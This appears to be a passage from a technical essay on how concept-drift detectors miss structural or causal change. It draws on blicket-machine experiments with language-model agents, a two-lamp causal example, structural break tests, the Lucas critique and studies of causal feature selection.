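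These games are easier than open-world learning in two ways. The rules are unfamiliar from the start, so the player expects to be ignorant and doesn't have to notice that old knowledge is out of date. The games are also deterministic, as ARC Prize points out, so if the same action in the same situation has a different result, the player's model must be wrong. STAGGER had to distinguish noise from change when a prediction failed, but these games have no noise.

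### A machine that changes its rule

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, April 2026) adapts an experiment that psychologists use with children, and changes the rule partway through. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The player has five objects, A to E, and must find out which are blickets and whether one is enough to light the machine or all are needed. In the main test, A and B together light it at first. After it has lit up three times, the rule changes without warning, and in the hardest version the machine then needs C, D and E together.

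Three agents played, all based on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first had only the task description. The second also had a four-stage plan to test single objects, then combinations, then reflect and verify. The third had the plan and four monitors. In each monitor, a smaller model scored the recent play from 0 to 10 on a question such as whether a reliable rule had stopped working. If the score was 6 or higher, the monitor added a new stage to the plan and notified the agent.

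Each agent played 50 games. Some games don't measure adaptation, because the agent answered before the rule changed. In others, the agent answered right after the third success, when the rule had just changed but the agent had seen no evidence of it, so the answer was bound to be wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Alderete and colleagues report.

| Agent | Answered before the change | Answered right at the change | Saw the change, right answer | Saw the change, wrong answer |
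|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 13 | 7 | 22 | 8 |
| With plan | 3 | 14 | 31 | 2 |
| With plan and monitors | 4 | 3 | 41 | 2 |

In games where the agent saw evidence of the change, it answered correctly 73.3% of the time without a plan, 93.9% with a plan, and 95.3% with both a plan and monitors. The plan accounts for nearly all of the improvement, because it made the agent test combinations systematically. The agent without a plan made eight errors, and in each one it named all five objects. The monitors mainly kept the agent playing long enough to see the evidence.

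Alderete and colleagues are generous in interpreting the monitors as a mechanism that expands the agent's hypothesis space. With five objects, there are 57 rules of the two permitted types, including "C, D and E together", so the right answer at any one moment was already in the original space, just as it was for STAGGER and FLORA. The agent had to add the idea that the rule could change, and a person had written that idea into the fourth monitor. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that their agents select from a repertoire fixed at design time, and they leave creating new entries from experience for future work. The agent without monitors also got 22 of 30 right, so the underlying model could evidently allow for a change of rule without being prompted.

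Two further conditions come closer to a structural change. In one, the machine lights up only if A goes on before B, so order becomes a relevant variable, though the task description never mentions it. The agent with plan and monitors solved 30% of these games and the bare model 20%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other condition, the right objects work only 70% of the time. The monitor for chance fired in 77% of the games, but the monitors brought no gain, and all three agents got between 73% and 77% right. Detecting the problem did not help the agents recover here, whereas agents in SAIL-ON recovered without detecting the change.

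Sonnet 4.5 is much weaker than the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 later in the year, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. But the distinction between choosing a listed hypothesis and inventing one doesn't depend on the model.

### Rules made of known parts

Whether a rule is new depends partly on what the learner has already seen, and a player's training data are usually too large to check. *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, October 2026) avoids this difficulty by using worlds small enough to control completely. Each is a puzzle on a 6 by 6 grid, in which every row and column contains the numbers 1 to 6 once. Two to four extra rules from a pool of 49 also apply. One such rule makes each number in row 6 three higher than the number in the same column of row 1, counting round from 6 to 1. If row 1 reads 1 5 3 6 2 4, row 6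 must read 4 2 6 3 5 1.

The experiment used a network with about a million weights, trained on 500 such worlds. One version received no information about the extra rules, another received a symbolic description of them, and a third received two solved puzzles from the same world. Most rules consist of parts, such as the type of rule, whether it concerns rows or columns, which ones, and the offset, which made it possible to test several degrees of novelty. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved without a wrong cell.

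| What is new in the test | No information | Description | Two solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Rules that never occurred together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule, though its parts had occurred together | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule whose parts had never all occurred together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

New combinations of familiar rules were almost as easy as familiar worlds. Performance fell sharply when the training data had kept apart rules or parts that the test combined. In the last row, the network did worse with a correct description than with none. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a network that always receives the rules never learns to infer them from the numbers in the grid, so it cannot use those numbers to recover when it misreads a new description. When they blanked out the description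 for half of the training puzzles, the score in the last row rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, while performance on familiar rules fell by one or two points.

The network therefore failed because of the worlds it was trained on, not because it lacked capacity. When Gangloff and Hůla added training worlds that contained the missing pairs of parts, accuracy on the same test worlds rose steeply. They tested only this one small network, whose weights stay fixed during the test, and make no claim about large language models.

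Even the hardest row concerns a familiar type of rule with a new setting. None of the tests contains a type of rule missing from the pool, and the symbolic description could not express one. The same is true, less strictly, of the other experiments. The blicket machine's second rule was one of the 57. ARC-AGI-3 restricts its games to what its designers call core knowledge, the basic notions they expect any player to have, so each game arranges familiar notions in an unfamiliar way. Langley would not see this as a defect, since he expects every revised model to use old forms.

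A model that writes programs, however, can consider far more hypotheses than FLORA's short list. A programming language can express any rule that a computer could calculate from what the player has seen, including rules that depend on the order in which objects went onto the machine. Astra's results show that such a model can search these rules well enough to outplay most people at unfamiliar games.

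A change is harder to handle when its cause never appears on the screen. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* mentions an invisible pendulum that hangs above the CartPole pole and sometimes hits it. An agent would see the pole jerk for no visible reason. If the jerks were regular, it could add a hidden object to its model and predict the next jerk. The blicket experiment had a similar hidden trigger, since the rule changed after a fixed number of successes, but the agents had to report only the new rule, not what triggered the change.

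Being able to act helps here too. STAGGER could not learn the concept "heavy" because nobody had recorded the weight of the blocks. An agent that could push the blocks would find out which were heavy, because those would move less.

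## Why a change of distribution is not a change of structure

Pushing a block is an experiment, and an experiment can reveal facts that no amount of watching would. Similarly, experimenting on two lamps, X and Y, can reveal facts that a minute-by-minute record of which lamps are on would not.

### Three changes to a pair of lamps

Each minute, a timer turns lamp X on or off with equal probability. A faulty relay connects X to lamp Y, which matches X in 90% of minutes. Both lamps are on in 45% of minutes, both are off in 45%, and only one is on in the other 10%. An electrician then rewires them so that the timer controls Y, and X matches Y in 90% of minutes. Every frequency in the records stays the same.

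The difference appears only when somebody takes control of lamp X. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, describe a system with a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on unrecorded factors. An intervention, written do(X = 1), deletes the equation for X, fixes X at 1 and leaves the other equations alone. For the lamps this gives

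old wiring: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9

new wiring: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5

Under the old wiring, Y usually follows when someone forces X on. Under the new wiring, the timer determines Y whatever happens to X. The hospital in the earlier proof could not detect a change because it lacked the outcomes. Here every outcome is recorded, but there is still no change in the data for a drift detector to detect. The new wiring matters to someone who uses X to control Y, but not to someone who only wants to predict Y from X, since the prediction is still right 90% of the time.

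In the second change, the old wiring stays in place, but someone resets the timer so that X is on in 95% of minutes instead of 50%.

| Share of minutes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| X on | 50% | 95% |
| Y on, when X is on | 90% | 90% |
| Y on, when X is off | 10% | 10% |
| Y on | 50% | 86% |
| X on, when Y is on | 90% | 99.4% |
| X on, when Y is off | 10% | 67.9% |

The Population Stability Index of X is 1.3, about five times the usual alarm level, although the relay works exactly as before. A model that predicts Y from X needs no revision, but one that predicts X from Y does, because the best guess for X is now "on" even when Y is off. The same turn of the timer is therefore virtual drift if Y is the outcome and real drift if X is the outcome.

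For the third change, suppose that the relay is perfect at first, so Y always equals X. Then a hidden switch, Z, starts to reverse Y in 30% of minutes, and the recorder has no column for Z. The error rate jumps from 0 to 30%. With 400 earlier records and the same setting as before, ADWIN would signal drift after about 95 more records. The program refits its model, but the best rule it can find is still "Y equals X", which is wrong 30% of the time. ADWIN has dropped the old results, so a 30% error rate no longer triggers an alarm. The next alarm might come when somebody removes the switch and the error rate falls back to 0.

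With a column for Z, a simple rule would make no errors. Without one, any evidence of Z in the two existing columns depends on how the switch behaves. If the switch stays on for an hour at a time, the errors come in runs, and a program that looked for runs would have evidence of a hidden cause. If Z is random from minute to minute, the records have the same distribution as those of a relay with 30% random faults, and no analysis of X and Y can tell the two apart.

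| Change | Total variation distance between old and new records | Error of the best rule for Y from X | Y on, when someone forces X on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed wiring | 0 | 10%, then 10% | 90%, then 50% |
| Reset timer | 0.45 | 10%, then 10% | 90%, then 90% |
| Hidden switch | 0.30 | 0%, then 30% | 100%, then 70% |

The largest shift in the records belongs to the only change that left the structure alone.

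### What records can say about causes

The lamps illustrate a general problem. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine what interventions would do. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) derives a gap between observational and interventional information that remains even with infinite observational data. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot tell from its past sales alone, because customers will react to the new pricing.

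Decisions based on past records can be wrong even when nothing has changed. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic where physicians give one treatment to the oldest 20% of patients and another to everybody else. Only the youngest patients recover. In one version of their model, 37.5% of patients given the second treatment recover and none of those given the first do, so the second looks better in the records. Yet 40% would recover if the clinic gave everybody the first treatment, against 30% with the second. The first treatment looks useless in the records because physicians gave it only to patients who were too old to recover with either.

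Changes can supply information that stable records lack. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) assume that a shift usually alters only a few mechanisms. Their method counts how many mechanisms must have changed under each possible causal graph and selects the graph with the fewest changes. After the timer's reset, the graph in which X drives Y needs one change, to the timer, while the reversed graph needs two, because both the frequency of Y and the dependence of X on Y are different. The method therefore finds the right direction, which it could not have done from either period alone.

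If someone had adjusted the relay on the same night, both graphs would need two changes, so the method could not distinguish between them. Perry and colleagues also assume that the graph is the same in every period. That assumption fails if an electrician reverses the arrow from one period to the next.

### Causal accounts of drift

Drift researchers have recently begun to use these ideas. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) define drift as a change in the causal model rather than in P(X, Y). The rewiring is drift under this definition but not under the usual one. They sort drift by its origin, which may be the outside influences on a system (the timer), the mechanism of an inner variable or of the outcome, or a confounder (a common cause of an input and the outcome). Their last category, structural drift, adds or removes arrows. For example,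 demand for a product may depend only on its price until a new policy makes a tax affect it directly.

Confounders can cause real drift without a change of mechanism. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors mostly give to severely ill patients. Suppose doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and that half of the severe cases and 90% of the mild ones recover, treated or not. If 20% of patients are severely ill, 70% of treated patients recover. If a bad winter raises the share of severe cases to 50%, only 58% of treated patients recover. The probability of recovery given treatment, P(Y|X), has changed, so this is real drift, but the treatment and the disease still work the same way.

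Pearl and Bareinboim use selection diagrams to mark where two populations may differ. These are causal graphs with an extra node that points at each mechanism suspected of being different. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect for each age group, and researchers want the effect in New York, where people are older. If the extra node points only at age, the effects for each age carry over, and the researchers reweight them:

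effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged z)

Suppose the treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older ones. If 30% of people in Los Angeles and 60% of people in New York are older, it helps 16% of people in Los Angeles and 22% in New York.

Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age, and skill merely tends to increase with age. Skill is higher in New York. If that is because New Yorkers are older, the estimate of 16% needs adjusting, but if it is because they learn earlier in life, the estimate is still right. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the difference "cannot be detected in the probability distribution P", so the researcher has to know which explanation is true before drawing the diagram. They also exclude from their method the extreme case in which two populations differ in the direction of causation.

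### Structural breaks and the Lucas critique

Economists met the problem decades earlier. Pearl and Bareinboim trace their treatment of interventions to Haavelmo's work of 1943 and that of Strotz and Wold in 1960. In 1960 Gregory Chow published the standard test for a "structural break" (a shift in a regression's coefficients). It fits one regression to the whole period and one to each half, then asks whether the split reduces the squared errors by more than chance would:

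F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors for the whole period, S₁ and S₂ are the sums for its two parts, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records in those parts, and k is the number of coefficients. A large F signals a break. Later versions search for the date of the break instead of assuming it.

For the lamps, a regression of Y on X has a slope of 0.8 before and after the rewiring, so the test finds no break. Resetting the timer also leaves that slope at 0.8, but it lowers the slope of X on Y from 0.8 to 0.32. Whether the test finds a "structural break" therefore depends on which lamp the economist chooses as the dependent variable. The hidden switch lowers the slope of Y on X from 1 to 0.4, and the test would detect this change without identifying the switch as its cause.

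In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that regressions on past data are a poor guide to new policies, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Suppose that firms raise output by half a per cent for every point by which inflation exceeds what they expect. While the central bank keeps inflation near 2%, firms expect 2%, and the records fit the line

output = 0.5 × inflation − 1

An official who treats this line as a mechanism concludes that 6% inflation would raise output by 2%. But once the bank aims for 6%, firms come to expect 6%, and output does not rise. The line has become 0.5 × inflation − 3. Chow's test could detect this break only after the policy had failed.

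The firms' rule did not change in this example. It appeared to change because the regression omitted expectations, just as the recorder omitted Z. Economists who follow Lucas call such a rule "structural" because it stays the same when policy changes. Pearl and Bareinboim use the word in a similar sense, but its meaning in structural break tests is very different.

### Is structure only a bigger distribution?

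One can object that the claim depends on leaving variables out of the data, and that "structure" is only a name for the distribution over a longer list of variables. If the data include a column for Z, the hidden switch becomes an ordinary change in P(X, Y, Z). If another column records when somebody sets X by hand, the rewiring becomes visible too. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) goes some way in this direction. Like Hinder and colleagues, it treats time as one more variable, and it explains a drift by finding the intervention that would reverse it.

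This is right in principle, at least if the list includes interventions. Adding the date is not enough, because the lamps' records have the same distribution before and after the rewiring. Suppose a technician sets X by hand, at random, in 1% of minutes. Over all records, the lamps' rate of agreement then falls from 90% to 89.6% after the rewiring, and a test with 5% false alarms would need roughly 60,000 records to detect that drop 95% of the time. If a column marks the technician's minutes, 13 of them are enough, because agreement in those minutes falls from 90% to 50%. Collecting 13 such minutes takes about 1,300 records.

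The longer list of variables turns a nearly hopeless problem into an easy one. But the drift detector did not add the column or send the technician. As with the density scores for pictures, the result depends on how somebody chose to describe the data. It is therefore true that structural change is distribution change over enough variables, but the whole difficulty is then in knowing which variables are enough.

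### Retraining a flexible model

A more practical objection is that none of this matters if the model is flexible and the data keep coming. A large network can fit almost any relation between its inputs and the outcome. When the new law on cancelling debts takes effect, retraining the network on a few months of new defaults may be all a lender needs, with no explicit description of the law.

This objection is strong where the columns still determine the outcome well and fresh labels arrive quickly, as in many drift benchmark streams. It fails for the hidden switch, because the best any network can do is pick the more common value of Y for each value of X. It also fails for the rewiring, because the retrained model is identical to the old one and would mislead anyone using X to control Y.

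Retraining also requires data. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) explains the appeal of sparse shifts. If a model consists of separate causal mechanisms, only the changed part needs adapting, whereas a non-causal model needs adapting throughout. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out how much data this can save in linear regression, given plenty of old data and a few labelled examples from the new population. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The first symptom differs between populations with different skin tones, and the second may or may not. The new examples are therefore used to choose between a model that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom.

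In favourable cases, the number of new examples needed grows with d, the number of features, instead of d/ε, where ε is the tolerated error above the best possible. With 20 features and an ε of 0.01, that is on the order of 20 examples instead of 2,000, ignoring constant factors. This requires the candidates to differ enough in accuracy on the new population. When the difference is small compared with 1 divided by the number of new examples, no algorithm can reliably pick the better one. Large shifts in the causal mechanisms produce large differences, so causal knowledge helps most when the change is large.

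### Streams that gain classes and columns

ECSMiner accommodates new classes, and Zhou's methods transfer a model from old sensors to new ones. New classes and new sensors are structural changes by the definition used here, so one could fairly reply that the stream literature has already refuted the claim.

It has refuted the broadest version, but a narrower one remains. In both cases a person supplies the new element, by naming the class or installing the sensor. Someone without a column for Z, like the forecaster who had no figures for Victoria, could not learn from these methods that one was needed. The rewiring brings neither a new class nor a new column, so it falls outside both cases. Zhou also writes that researchers have rarely studied the fourth kind of change on his list, a new objective.

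*Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) offers a more surprising counterexample, in which a model's errors contain information about a variable it never had. Suppose an outcome depends on a missing cause with strength a, and that the ordinary noise is symmetric while the missing cause is lopsided, with a few very high values. The errors are then lopsided too:

third moment of errors = a³ × third moment of the missing cause

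If the two moments are 16 and 2, then a is 2, and the program can infer how strongly the missing cause acts before it has any record of that cause together with the outcome. This improves on treating the errors as noise. But the method needs the distribution of the missing cause from another dataset, so somebody must already know what is missing. It also needs assumptions about the form of the relation and the noise.

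### When a causal graph does not help prediction

If structure matters, models built on causes should cope better with new conditions. Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested this on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used expert knowledge to pick the features that almost certainly influence the outcome, such as education and former smoking for diabetes. They trained some models on only these features and others on all available features, then tested them on groups absent from training. For diabetes, these were people of a different race.

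On all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only the causal features experts chose, both on familiar groups and on new ones. Their accuracy also fell no more from familiar groups to new ones. Even adding effects of the outcome, such as the high blood pressure that diabetes can cause, improved accuracy on new groups. Algorithms that search for causal features did no better than the experts.

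Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many supposedly causal features changed their relation to the outcome between groups, which suggests wrong labels or hidden confounders, while many non-causal features hardly changed theirs. When they generated artificial data in which the non-causal relations reverse, the causal model performed better.

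A small version shows how big a shift that takes. Let the outcome be x + s × r + noise, where x is the causal feature, r is another feature whose relation to the outcome is unstable, and all three terms have a variance of 1. Training takes place with s = 1, and s may be different afterwards. The squared errors are

model with x and r: 1 + (1 − s)²

model with x alone: 1 + s²

If s stays at 1, the model that uses the unstable relation has an error of 1 and the model that ignores it has an error of 2. If s reverses to −1, the first model's error rises to 5 and the second's stays at 2. The errors are equal at s = 0.5, so the relation has to lose more than half its strength before ignoring it gives the lower error. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, causal features do better only under a strong shift. They write that their results do not contradict the theory but show how seldom its assumptions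 hold in such data.

A causal graph can add little to a model's predictions even where causes matter. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, trained 1,240 models to predict events in small simulated worlds with several agents, using demonstrations in which a set share of the agents' actions was random. Models trained with more random actions recovered better causal graphs and made smaller errors when the agents later behaved differently. Among models trained with the same share, however, a better graph did not mean smaller errors, and a model without a graph did equally well. The graph helped only when the agents saw only part of their world or when its layout changed, and a corrupted graph was worse than none.

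These results are good evidence against the popular remedy of keeping only the causal features. They do not bear on the lamp example, where the question is what happens when somebody sets X rather than how well X predicts Y in a slightly different population. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the random actions accounted for most of the result, much as the technician's 13 minutes did.

### What every method holds fixed

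The last objection is that the claim sets an unfair standard, since no method can cope with arbitrary change. Zhou notes that learning is impossible in general if the distribution may change at every moment in unknown ways. Pearl and Bareinboim write that nothing carries over to a target environment that is arbitrary or drastically different. A causal model therefore copes with arbitrary change no better than a drift detector does.

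Each method has to hold something fixed. Drift methods hold the columns fixed and usually assume that recent records resemble the next ones. The sparse-shift method holds the graph and at least one mechanism fixed. Agents that repair their own models hold fixed the forms a repair can take. Recent work on "structural shift" makes similar assumptions. In *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models*, Zhou (2026; not the Zhou of the forest sensors) trains models using a supplied vocabulary of possible changes. The tests use new values and new combinations of those changes, and the paper makes no claim about changes of a new kind.

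The claim about drift methods therefore concerns the assumption they make, which is sensible for a credit file or a price series in an ordinary year. The assumption is also appropriate when we expect a timer to change, but if we expect an electrician to change the wiring, we need a program that can consider both wirings and switch lamp X on itself. Even that program will miss the hidden switch unless its designers allowed for unrecorded causes.
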